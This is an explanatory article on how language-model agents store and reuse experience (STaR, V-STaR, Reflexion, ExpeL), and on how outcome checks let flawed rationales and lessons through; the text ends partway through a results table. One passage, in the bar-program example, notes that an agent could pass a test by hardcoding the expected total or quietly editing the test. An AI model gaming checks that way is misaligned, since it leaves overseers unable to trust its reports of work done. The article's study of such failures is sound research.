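# How language-model agents store and reuse experience, and how that experience is checked

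## What an agent stores, and what a successful outcome shows about it

A language model, usually a large neural network, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes text by repeatedly selecting a token and adding it to the sequence. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives before it begins. A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools or acting in an environment. It might open a file, run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. Each result goes back into the prompt before the model generates its next action.

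An agent set up this way carries nothing over to the next task. Its weights don't change and its prompt starts afresh, so if it took an hour to work out how a company's billing system behaves, it will need the hour again tomorrow. Since 2022, researchers have built many systems that save something from past attempts for later use. Stored experience is the general name for what these systems save, which can be the whole record of an attempt, a piece of reasoning, a written lesson or a program.

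The record of one attempt is called a trajectory. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the sequence of observations and actions in a session, (o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T). Most systems add a note of how the attempt ended. That note comes from an outcome check, which tests only the end result, such as whether the answer matches the answer key, the program passes its tests, or the score went up. A process check tests the reasoning or the steps that led to the result. Outcome checks take little effort to run and are often automatic, and most methods for reusing experience rely on one to decide what to keep.

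### Weights or an external store

Experience can also be stored in the model itself. In fine-tuning, developers continue a model's training on selected examples, adjusting the weights so that similar text becomes more probable. The agent can then use the experience without looking it up or including it in the prompt. But each lesson is mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so nobody can read it separately, and removing a bad one may require retraining. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate memory inside the model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion, and external records as the strongest for provenance, the record of which attempts and earlier items a stored item came from.

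An external store is a collection of text, code or files outside the model. The system copies parts of it into the prompt when a new task comes up, without changing the model's weights. A person can read, correct or delete an entry. The approach also works with commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives that as one reason for choosing it, along with the cost of fine-tuning and the risk that fine-tuning weakens a model's general abilities. Products now work this way too. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the company's model Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions, and load them when a task calls for them. The drawback is that everything has to pass through the prompt, which has limited room. The system has to find the right entry, and the model then has to use it.

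Four systems cover most of this range. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) has a model answer questions with written reasoning, then fine-tunes it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) leaves the weights unchanged. Its agent writes a criticism of each failed attempt, which is added to its prompt when it tries the same task again. *ExpeL*, first released later in 2023, gathers attempts at many training tasks and draws up a list of lessons for tasks the agent has not yet seen. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) scores programs with automated evaluators, stores them in a database, and uses them in later prompts as material for new versions.

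Agents store different kinds of items. STaR stores rationales, which are the written reasoning a model gives before its answer. A lesson is a general statement in words that a model draws from one or more trajectories. A skill is a stored procedure or piece of code that an agent can call or follow again, such as the routines that the Minecraft agent Voyager collects. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide experience more broadly into raw and condensed. Raw experience consists of detailed traces of successful attempts, which an agent can imitate, and condensed experience consists of summaries and rules distilled from both successes and failures.

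### From attempt to reuse

These systems follow much the same cycle wherever they store experience. The agent attempts a task, something evaluates the result, a model extracts an item from the record of the attempt, and the system stores it. On a later task, the system retrieves the item and the agent reuses it.

Suppose a bar has a program that emails the owner the day's takings. One morning the total is too low, so the owner asks a coding agent to fix it and provides a test that compares the program's total for yesterday with the till's record. The agent reads the code and suspects the library that handles dates. It installs a newer version, restarts the program to load the new version, and runs the test. The totals match. The agent then stores this note: "The old date library drops orders placed after midnight. If totals are too low, upgrade the library." But the old library handled dates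 correctly. The program had been using an outdated copy of the order list, and the restart made it reload the list.

Call the task *x*, the trajectory *τ* and the outcome *s*. The evaluator is the program, environment or model that delivers the outcome check, and it acts as a function of the task and the trajectory:

*s* = *E*(*x*, *τ*)

*s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, though some evaluators return a score instead. In the bar example, the evaluator *E* is the comparison with the till. Shinn and colleagues used several kinds of evaluator in one paper: exact match with a known answer, hand-written rules, tests the model wrote for itself, and a second language model acting as judge.

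Each attempt leaves a record (*x*, *τ*, *s*), and a lesson *ℓ* is a function of one or more records:

*ℓ* = *F*((*x*₁, *τ*₁, *s*₁), …, (*x*ₖ, *τ*ₖ, *s*ₖ))

With *k* = 1 the agent reflects on a single attempt, as it did for the bar. ExpeL also compares a failure with a success at the same task, and looks for patterns across successes at different tasks. Rewriting many trajectories or older lessons into fewer, more general ones is called consolidation. In practice *F* is usually a language model following an instruction, so *ℓ* can contain any of the errors found in generated text. The model also has little information to work from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), each record holds a task, a trajectory and one success-or-failure label, with no reference solution or expert explanation. The paper therefore treats whatever a model writes about the run as an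 interpretation of it.

An admission check decides whether *ℓ* may enter the store *M*. The check may only require that *s* = 1, and some systems also admit lessons from failures without further testing. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that a new item should stay in quarantine until its source and authority have been checked, a step they call "the missing gate". Of the 435 works they catalogued, 269 deal with retrieving stored material and 87 with validating it. Most of those 87 validate material only by filtering it during retrieval.

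On a new task the system retrieves some part of *M*, often the entries whose tasks most resemble the new one. Luo and colleagues write the agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

*a*ₜ ~ *π*_θ(*a*ₜ | *I*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

The symbol *θ* stands for the model's weights, *I* for its standing instructions, *o*ₜ for the latest observation and *m*ₜ for the retrieved material. An external store supplies *m*ₜ and leaves *θ* unchanged. STaR changes *θ* instead, and its model doesn't need *m*ₜ.

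### Four claims about one lesson

When the bar's agent meets its lesson again, in a prompt, next to a new task, the lesson arrives with the standing of something that worked. Anyone who relies on it is relying on up to four separate claims:

1. The outcome was truly achieved: the program now reports the right takings.
2. The stored content is correct: the old library does drop orders placed after midnight.
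3. The content caused the success: upgrading the library is what mended the total.
4. The content will help on other tasks: upgrading the library will mend low totals elsewhere.

*E*(*x*, *τ*) does not depend on the lesson *ℓ*. The comparison with the till was finished before the agent wrote its lesson about date libraries, and the result would have been the same whatever the lesson said. The outcome check therefore directly tests only whether the takings are now right, not any other item in the list.

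Even there it is only as good as the evaluator. The owner's test covers a single day, so an agent could pass it by typing yesterday's correct total into the code. An agent could also pass by quietly editing the test. A language model acting as judge can be mistaken. But suppose the bar's program really does work again.

The statement about the library is still false. To discover that, someone would have to test the old version on an order stamped half past midnight, and nothing in the attempt required that test. This is a false positive, an attempt that passes the outcome check although its reasoning, lesson or code is wrong. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a flawed lesson from a successful attempt is stored, the agent retrieves it for every similar task and treats it as trusted precedent. The paper also describes the reverse error, in which a sound plan fails because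 the agent carried it out badly, and the agent then writes a lesson against the plan.

A stored statement can be correct without identifying what caused the success. An agent could just as easily have stored the true remark that the old library no longer receives security updates, which had no part in the repair. The passing test doesn't show what fixed the bar either, because the agent had both changed the library and restarted the program. Finding out would take two more runs from the broken state, one with the restart alone and one with the new library but the old copy of the order list still in memory. Lee and colleagues point out that a single label doesn't show which of a trajectory's many actions produced the outcome, so any method that learns from the label relies on a guess. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, call this the credit assignment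 problem.

An agent can succeed for reasons unrelated to anything it did. If a server was down and recovered by itself, whatever the agent tried last would look like the fix. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) connects this to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known at the time. Baron and Hershey described this bias in people in 1988. When a sound decision fails by chance, or a poor one succeeds by chance, an agent can store the wrong lesson and treat it as a general rule.

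Suppose the agent next works for a bakery whose totals are also too low, but because someone entered the prices without tax. The task is worded like the bar's, so the system retrieves the lesson from the bar, and the agent upgrades a library that had nothing to do with the problem. Even a correct lesson from the bar, such as "Restart the program to clear an outdated order list", would not have fixed the bakery's totals. Repairing a failure is different from generalizing from it, and *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) takes its title from this difference.

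A false lesson can still help the agent. Suppose a second bar has the same software and the same outdated list. The agent upgrades the library, the upgrade requires a restart, and the restart corrects the total. The wrong explanation now has two successes behind it, so a system that counts successes will rank it higher than before. That higher rank is justified if the agent uses the lesson only as a recipe, but the recipe will stop working when a program can load a new library without restarting.

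Transfer means that a stored item helps on tasks other than those it came from. Testing for it requires comparing the same agent on the same new tasks with and without the item, usually on held-out tasks that were not used to build the store. The comparison must also count harm. Lee and colleagues separate Gain, the rate at which memory turns failures into successes, from Regression, the rate at which it turns successes into failures, because the two can cancel out in an average. A later success also doesn't prove that the agent used what it retrieved. Zhao, Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the causal dependence of an agent's decisions on the experience in its prompt, and they test for it by altering the experience and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

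Some designs already treat the claims separately. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a system for robots, saves a correction to lasting memory only after the revised strategy has passed a new check. It also records where each lesson applies, so that a lesson learned on one robot body carries over to another only if the preconditions match. This is a better safeguard than the bar's agent had, but the new check is still a check of the outcome. An agent that repeated the upgrade and the restart together would pass it every time and keep the false explanation.

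Some systems store the same thing they check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve's evaluator as deterministic code that runs a candidate program and scores it, for instance by counting the edges in a graph the program builds. The scored program itself goes into the database, and its score doesn't depend on any explanation of why it worked. Whether the program would be useful on a different problem remains open.

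For lessons and rationales, a passed outcome check is weaker, indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how often wrong content passes. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, and its explanation is right in 50 and wrong in the other 50. If 45 of the attempts with a right explanation succeed, and 30 of those with a wrong one also succeed, the store receives 75 explanations, of which 60% are right, a small improvement on the 50% the agent started with. If only 5 of the attempts with a wrong explanation succeed, the share rises to 90%, and the outcome check filters explanations nearly as well as a process check would, with much less effort. Zelikman and colleagues relied on this kind of filtering in STaR. They assumed that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones, and they trained on the former without checking the reasoning itself.

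## STaR, 2022: training a model on reasoning that reached the right answer

By 2022 researchers knew that language models solve more problems when they write out their reasoning before the answer. Training a model to do this required thousands of examples of written reasoning, called rationales. People could write them by hand, which was expensive, or a program could generate them from templates, which worked only if a general method for the problem was already known. Questions with answers but no rationales were much easier to find. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with a large set of such questions and about ten worked examples, and has the model write the missing rationales.

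### The procedure

Zelikman and colleagues begin with an ordinary pretrained model *M*, a set of questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … and their right answers *y*₁, *y*₂, …. One round goes like this:

1. The model receives each question *x*ᵢ, preceded by the worked examples, and generates a rationale *r̂*ᵢ and an answer *ŷ*ᵢ.
2. A program compares *ŷ*ᵢ with *y*ᵢ and keeps the rationale if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program puts the right answer into the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization. If the new answer matches, the program keeps the new rationale but deletes the hint, as if the model had found the answer unaided.
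4. The researchers fine-tune *M* on everything kept in steps 2 and 3.
5. The fine-tuned model generates the rationales for the next round. The rounds stop when accuracy stops rising.

Every round of training starts again from the original *M* to reduce the risk of overfitting. Each round's model therefore passes on only the rationales it writes, and a fresh copy of *M* is trained on them. These rationales are the stored experience, and the only check before keeping one is whether its final answer matches the correct answer.

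Leaving out the hints, the quantity that this procedure tries to raise is the expected number of right answers:

*J*(*M*) = Σᵢ 𝔼[ 𝟙(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) ]

The symbol 𝔼 means the average over the rationales and answers that the model might generate for question *i*, and 𝟙(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. To raise *J*, training follows its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases it fastest:

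∇*J*(*M*) = Σᵢ 𝔼[ 𝟙(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇ log *p*_M(*ŷ*ᵢ, *r̂*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ]

The last factor is the direction that makes this particular rationale and answer more probable. The factor before it filters out attempts with wrong answers by multiplying them by 0. An attempt with a right answer makes its whole text more probable, including the rationale, even if the rationale is unsound. STaR only approximates this gradient, because it takes the model's most probable output instead of a random sample and makes many updates on the same batch of text.

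### Results in 2022

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The first task was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the carrying written out line by line. With worked examples alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round of STaR with hints raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of all the sums right. A copy of GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without working got 76.3% right. When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on. This is good evidence that it had learned a procedure for adding rather than memorized answers.

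The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

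On CommonsenseQA, STaR came within a point of the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned on answers. STaR without hints beat answer-only training while using about 70% of the questions. These scores are now outdated. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) reached 77% on GSM8K by training a model half the size of GPT-J in the same general way. They also report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two reasoning models released in 2025, included a STaR stage in their training.

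To test whether STaR had improved the rationales as well as the answers, Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the earlier one. They also preferred STaR's rationales to ones written by people, which the researchers attributed to the poor quality of the human set. The test was small, with ten questions per worker, and it measured how convincing readers found a rationale rather than whether it was valid.

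Some of the rationales with right answers were plainly invalid. One question asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The model's rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was "tree". That answer is right, so the rationale would pass STaR's check.

### What a right answer reveals about a rationale

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the share of kept rationales that are valid. Call a rationale valid if its steps are correct and together support the answer. Let *v* be the share of valid rationales among everything the model generates, *a* the chance that a valid one ends in the right answer, and *g* the chance that an invalid one does. A randomly chosen rationale is then valid and right with probability *v*·*a*, and invalid and right with probability (1 − *v*)·*g*. STaR keeps both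 groups, so the valid share of what it keeps is

*P*(valid | right answer) = *v*·*a* / (*v*·*a* + (1 − *v*)·*g*)

Suppose the model generates 1,000 rationales, of which 400 are valid (*v* = 0.4), and valid reasoning always reaches the right answer (*a* = 1). On true-or-false questions, an invalid rationale reaches the right answer about half the time, so *g* = 0.5. The answer check then keeps all 400 valid rationales and 300 of the 600 invalid ones, so about 57% of the stored rationales are valid. With five options and *g* = 0.2, it keeps only 120 invalid rationales, and 77% of those stored are valid. If the answer is a number that invalid reasoning rarely reaches, say *g* = 0.01, it keeps 6 invalid rationales, and 98.5% of those stored are valid.

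The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a rationale is valid are *v* to 1 − *v*, and a right answer multiplies them by *a*/*g*. If valid and invalid reasoning reach the right answer equally often (*a* = *g*), the check removes wrong answers but doesn't change the proportion of invalid reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues noted this problem on CommonsenseQA, where a model gets about 20% right by chance and about 30% with simple tricks, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question. In arithmetic, however, wrong working nearly always gave a wrong sum. They said the method is limited on tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no decisions, because these yield many poor rationales. They left how to filter out bad reasoning in such cases as an open problem.

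The STaR paper also reports that sampling more varied attempts to get more training data can make a model worse. A model that guesses at random ten times on a five-option question has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being right at least once, without any valid reasoning. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and training on these gave consistently worse models. The effect was clearest in arithmetic, where the written working became nonsensical and the model stopped improving.

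### Hints weaken the check

In the rationalization step, the model is given the correct answer as a hint, so it can end any rationale with that answer and pass the check. This pushes *g* toward 1 in the formula. If *a* and *g* are both 1, the valid share of the kept rationales is *v*, the same as it would be without the check. Here *v* is probably lower than elsewhere, because the model has just failed these questions.

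Zelikman and colleagues give an example of this from a run that included some hinted examples in the training. The question was where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The official answer, oddly, was "train station". In its rationale, the model described an airport as a place where people wait for flights, and then answered "train station".

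Deleting the hint before training adds a second problem. The model learns to produce the rationale from the question alone, though it wrote that rationale knowing the answer. If the steps really do lead from the question to the answer, this does no harm, and the model has gained a solution it could not find by itself. If they don't, the model has practised justifying an answer it got from the hint, and it will have no hint at test time.

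There is still a reasonable case for hints, because without them STaR learns nothing from questions the model never gets right and stops improving once it runs out of questions it can solve. Working backward from a known answer is also a sound way to find an argument. With a hint, the model samples a rationale *r* from *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*) instead of *p*(*r* | *x*), where *x* is the question and *y* is the answer, and good rationales may be more common there. Hints sped up the learning of arithmetic and added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K. Three years later, Koh and colleagues switched hints off for both of their mathematics datasets because they noticeably lowered accuracy.

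### Training only on certified reasoning

The formula predicts the most trouble for true-or-false questions. Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, including two of STaR's authors, ran STaR on such questions in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023). The questions came from PrOntoQA, a collection of logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether a statement is true or false by reasoning in one to five steps from premises such as "every wumpus is feisty".

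The LogicGuide tool links the model to a theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of formal logic. The model first restates the puzzle's premises in a formal language. Whenever it begins a step marked as an inference, the theorem prover works out which statements follow from the formal statements so far, and the model must choose one of them. The model then continues in ordinary English, so the result is still a readable rationale that STaR can train on.

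The researchers ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, with 200 puzzles per attempt at building the training set, and tested it on puzzles it had not seen. They compared three admission checks:

- Without LogicGuide, they kept every rationale with a right answer. Accuracy did not improve in any meaningful way.
- With LogicGuide, they again kept every rationale with a right answer. Accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round.
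- With LogicGuide, they kept only the solutions whose formal steps established the answer. Accuracy reached as much as 86%.

The last two versions make the fairest comparison because the model had the same tool in both. They differed in whether they included solutions in which the model made a few certified steps, got stuck and then guessed correctly. Leaving those solutions out gave the better result. The comparison covers one model on one kind of puzzle, so the size of the gain may differ elsewhere, but the formula does predict a gain.

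The theorem prover's certificate guarantees that each step follows from the formal premises, but not that the model translated the English correctly. In the team's tests of LogicGuide, 1.6% of solutions formally derived a wrong answer, mostly because the model had dropped a "not". The same limitation applies whenever a machine-checked proof is used to decide whether to accept a claim first made in ordinary language.

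Poesia and colleagues found a case where plain outcome filtering did help. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger model, on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on ReClor, which contains reasoning questions from law and business school entrance exams. The original model scored 52.5%. Training on ordinary solutions with right answers raised this to 58.3%, and training on LogicGuide solutions raised it to 65%. A stronger model presumably reasons validly more often, and a higher *v* makes the same check more reliable.

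### Right answers without a derivation

False positives occur even on open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found many on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and three other sets of mathematics problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess succeeds once in a thousand times. They had trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, the same signal as in STaR's formula.

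Four annotators reviewed these false positives, and the team sorted the flaws into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was skipping a condition, for example dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. In 22 cases a wrong method happened to give the right number, such as "simplifying" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Other solutions generalized from a few examples (21), relied on an unproved assumption that happened to hold (18), or contained an error that didn't affect the answer (15). The remaining 21 had what the researchers call miracle steps, where the correct result simply appears after some confused or failed working.

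To find out where the right answer came from, the team made the model answer with no reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the problem set, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems. The figure was 83% for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems with other false positives. The researchers think that many of these answers were in the model's original training data and that it could recall them without being able to derive them. They call the link between miracle steps and recall a correlation, since a model might also narrow down the candidates by rough estimation.

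Either way, the finding means *g* should be read as the chance that this model gets this question right without valid reasoning, rather than as one divided by the number of possible answers. For a famous competition problem, that chance may be high even though the answer is a three-digit number.

Larger models of 2025 had the same weakness to a lesser degree. On 32 questions where every right answer from the small model had been a false positive, Mang and colleagues counted 4 false positives out of 29 for GPT-5 and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. The researchers chose those questions because they were prone to false positives, so the figures are a poor guide to the usual rate. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the rate during an ordinary training run for a model that answers questions about images. Of about 230,000 attempts, 8.9% had a right answer but faulty reasoning, which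 by their counts is roughly 15% of the attempts that a check of the answer alone would have accepted.

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome check with a process check. For each training problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, a list of things that a sound solution must do, such as verifying the conditions of a theorem before using it. A smaller model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and that score became the reward. The main measure was the share of AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. It rose from 26.7% with the outcome reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more explicit.

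The rubric-trained model also did better when the researchers counted only final answers, so rewarding sound reasoning had not reduced its accuracy. But the process check was a model and made mistakes. Among solutions with a perfect score of 10, 17.6% were false positives. Gemini also judged the final results, although a comparison with human judgments found no bias toward the rubric-trained model. The researchers could not separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of using a much stronger model as teacher.

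False positives in the training set did little damage in an experiment by Lu and colleagues. They fine-tuned the same model on four sets of 50,000 examples, with false positives making up 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Between the 0% and 30% sets, the score fell from 63.1% to 61.3% on We-Math and from 78.6% to 77.0% on MathVista, both tests of visual mathematics. It barely changed on a test of reading high-resolution images. Even with 30% false positives, the model scored higher on all five tests than it had before training. A rationale with one invented detail still contains many correct steps, which may be why the model could learn from it. The scores were based on final answers, so the reasoning itself could have declined without lowering them.

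### Whether wrong reasoning dies out

A defender of STaR can argue that the first round's errors don't matter much because the method runs for many rounds. In the true-or-false case, 57% of the stored rationales were valid after one round. If each new model generates valid rationales at the same rate as they appear in the store it was trained on, the check doubles the odds of validity again each round, and the valid share rises to 73% after the second round and 84% after the third. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a theorem in *RL-STaR*.

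They model reasoning as a fixed number of steps. At each step the model picks one of *M* possible intermediate results (here *M* is a number, not the model), and exactly one of them is correct. The probability of picking it is

(1 + (*M* − 1)·*δ*) / *M*

where *δ* = 0 means pure guessing and *δ* close to 1 means almost perfect reasoning. Chang and colleagues prove that if *δ* is above 0 at every step, it rises with every round and approaches 1. The share of kept rationales with any wrong step then shrinks to zero. One step at the level of guessing is also tolerable, because the other steps pull it up. With two such steps the proof gives no improvement at all. This agrees with an observation from the original experiments, where GPT-2, a weaker model than GPT-J, could not get started even on arithmetic.

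Their smallest example has two questions, two steps and two possible results per step. With *δ* = 0.2 at the start, the model picks correctly 60% of the time at each step. About 31% of the rationales kept in the first round contain a wrong middle step. That falls to 16% in the second round, 4% in the third and under 0.2% in the fourth. Training can therefore nearly eliminate these errors even when the chance of guessing correctly is high. This happens because a wrong middle result belongs to the other question, and a model that is better than chance at the second step will usually go on to the other question's answer, which the check rejects.

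This depends mainly on the assumption that the model sees only the latest intermediate result at each step. Language models normally see the question and everything written since. Chang and colleagues work out what happens in the small example if the second step can also use the question. After the first filter, every kept rationale ends in the right answer for its question, whatever the middle step was. The model therefore learns to answer from the question alone and ignore the middle step. From then on, rationales with a wrong middle step always pass the filter, *g* equals *a*, and the 31% does not change in later rounds.

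Chang and colleagues argue that real models come close to meeting the assumption, because each step depends mostly on the few before it. That is surely true for some tasks, such as written addition, where each digit needs only the current column and the carry. STaR also worked best on addition. But the recalled answers that Mang and colleagues found go directly from question to answer, which the assumption rules out. The theorem's own tests can't show whether real models meet the assumption, because the researchers built it into the experiments. They retrained small models from scratch on toy tasks, such as converting numbers from 0 to 7 into binary, and limited the models' input to the previous step. Wrong rationales did become rarer from round to round in these experiments, as predicted.

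The theory also leaves out hints, for simplicity, and changes in the mix of questions during training. It makes sense to spend more effort on harder questions as a model improves, but valid reasoning is rarer on them. When Koh and colleagues shifted effort this way, false positives among the kept rationales rose by 9% on average across four datasets, as judged by GPT-4o. Average accuracy on their six tests fell from 75.9% to 68.3%, though nearly all of the drop came from one test of causal reasoning. Mixing easier questions back in while the model was still weak solved the problem.

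Even when wrong reasoning fails more often than right reasoning, the difference may be too small to learn from with a reasonable number of samples. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a puzzle called parity. The input is a row of random bits, each 0 or 1. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at certain secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has to learn which positions count, and it reasons by picking them one at a time and updating a running result.

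Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the model uses 1, 2 and 4. Its answer is right whenever bits 3 and 4 are equal, so a rationale with a wrong step still gives the right bit half the time. A correct first step barely raises that chance while the later steps are still guesses. If the model has a 1-in-64 chance of completing the chain correctly after a correct first step, that step leads to the right bit in 50.8% of attempts, compared with 50% for a wrong one, and it takes a great many attempts to detect the difference.

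Bu and colleagues prove that, for *d* input bits and *k* secret positions, their training method needs at least on the order of *d*^(2*k*+2) samples if it checks only the final bit. If it trains the model to get the correct result after one position, then after two, and so on, it needs at most about (*k* + 1)·*d*² samples. Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors. In their experiment with eight bits and three secret positions, the staged method needed 76 samples and the direct one about 1.6 million, and the directly trained model still gave weight to wrong positions. The staged method also checks only outcomes, but it does so after each step, so together the checks work much like a process check. The proof covers a simplified model in which only one part can learn, so the exact numbers don't transfer to a commercial system.

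### V-STaR: learning from the failures too

STaR discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer. V-STaR, which Hosseini and colleagues published in 2024, uses those attempts to train a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. Chang and colleagues describe the verifier's training as direct preference optimization, a method that teaches a model to favour some texts over others, here correct solutions over incorrect ones. For a new question, the first model generates several solutions and the verifier picks the best, as Koh and colleagues explain.

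The labels still come from the answer key, so a solution with a miracle step is labeled correct. A verifier can nevertheless learn something about reasoning from these labels, because it trains on many solutions. If a certain kind of mistake leads to a wrong answer four times out of five, the verifier can learn to give a low score to solutions that contain it, including the fifth, which was labeled correct. It can therefore recover some of the information that STaR loses by judging each attempt separately. But it can learn only about mistakes that tend to change the answer. If the model recalls the answer whatever it writes beforehand, good and bad derivations are labeled correct equally often, and the verifier can't learn to tell them apart, however many examples it sees. It might also learn to recognize plausible final answers and largely ignore the steps.

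Teaching a model that difference takes information about the reasoning itself. Lu and colleagues gave two judge models 30,000 false positives and varied the reference they could check against. Given only the correct final answer, the judges rejected 50% and 55% of the faulty solutions. Given a full worked solution, both rejected about 82%. This comparison somewhat favours worked solutions, because the researchers had used a judge with access to them to collect the false positives. But people checked 1,000 of the cases and confirmed errors in 95.8%, so the judges with only the final answer did miss about half of the faulty solutions.

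## Reflexion, 2023: retrying a task with written self-criticism

When an agent retries a task it failed, Reflexion gives it a written criticism of the failed attempt. STaR and V-STaR instead turn past attempts into training data.

### The loop

Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three components:

- The actor attempts the task. In most experiments it alternates written thoughts with actions, a format called ReAct.
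- The evaluator scores the trajectory, usually as a pass or a fail.
- The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do next time.

Call the trajectory of attempt *t* *τ*ₜ and the memory *mem*. After a failure, the evaluator *M*ₑ and the self-reflection model *M*ₛᵣ produce a score and a reflection:

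*r*ₜ = *M*ₑ(*τ*ₜ)

*sr*ₜ = *M*ₛᵣ(*τ*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *mem*)

The system adds *sr*ₜ to *mem*, and the actor restarts the task with *mem* in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the retries run out. The memory holds only the latest one to three reflections, because the models of 2023 had little room in their prompts. The system does not check what the self-reflection model writes before adding it to memory.

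In a reflection, the model can identify the action that went wrong and propose another. Shinn and colleagues compare the reflection to a gradient, which gives the direction of improvement when STaR trains a model. But the evaluator supplies only a score of 0, so both the diagnosis and the proposed action come from the model's interpretation of the trajectory.

### A wrong diagnosis followed by a success

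One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers and then went to desk 1, where the simulation listed both a mug and a desk lamp. The agent took the mug and began planning where to look for a lamp. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp. It wrote that it had found one and tried twice to use it, but failed the task.

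In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and the mug second, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded.

The first attempt failed because the agent overlooked a lamp on the desk in front of it. The order made no difference, because the successful attempt also took the mug first. The useful part of the reflection was probably the lamp's location, although Shinn and colleagues present the reflection as the agent recognizing its mistake.

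The evaluator scored the second trajectory but not the reflection, so the outcome check could not detect the wrong diagnosis. A reflection affects the score only through what the actor does next, and the actor may ignore the false part, use a true detail, or do better by chance.

The same thing happens in a question-answering example. The question was which profession the writers John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster share. The agent answered "novelist and screenwriter", which the evaluator rejected, and then "novelist", which it accepted. In its reflection, the agent blamed the failure on its assumption that the two men had the same profession, although they do.

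Correct diagnoses still seem to matter. *BenchTrace* (2026) scores a reflection on whether it detects the failure, locates the step that caused it and explains the cause. Agents whose reflections got all three right were significantly more likely to avoid the failure later. Detecting the failure made no difference, and agents that located the step but didn't correctly explain the cause avoided the failure less often. These are correlations, so some failures may be easier both to explain and to avoid.

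### What judged the attempts in 2023

The three main experiments used different evaluators and different baselines.

| Benchmark | Evaluator during the retries | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | A hand-written rule for spotting a stuck agent | The same agent, retrying without reflections | 22 points over 12 attempts |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions | Exact match with the reference answer | The same agent, retrying without reflections | 20 points |
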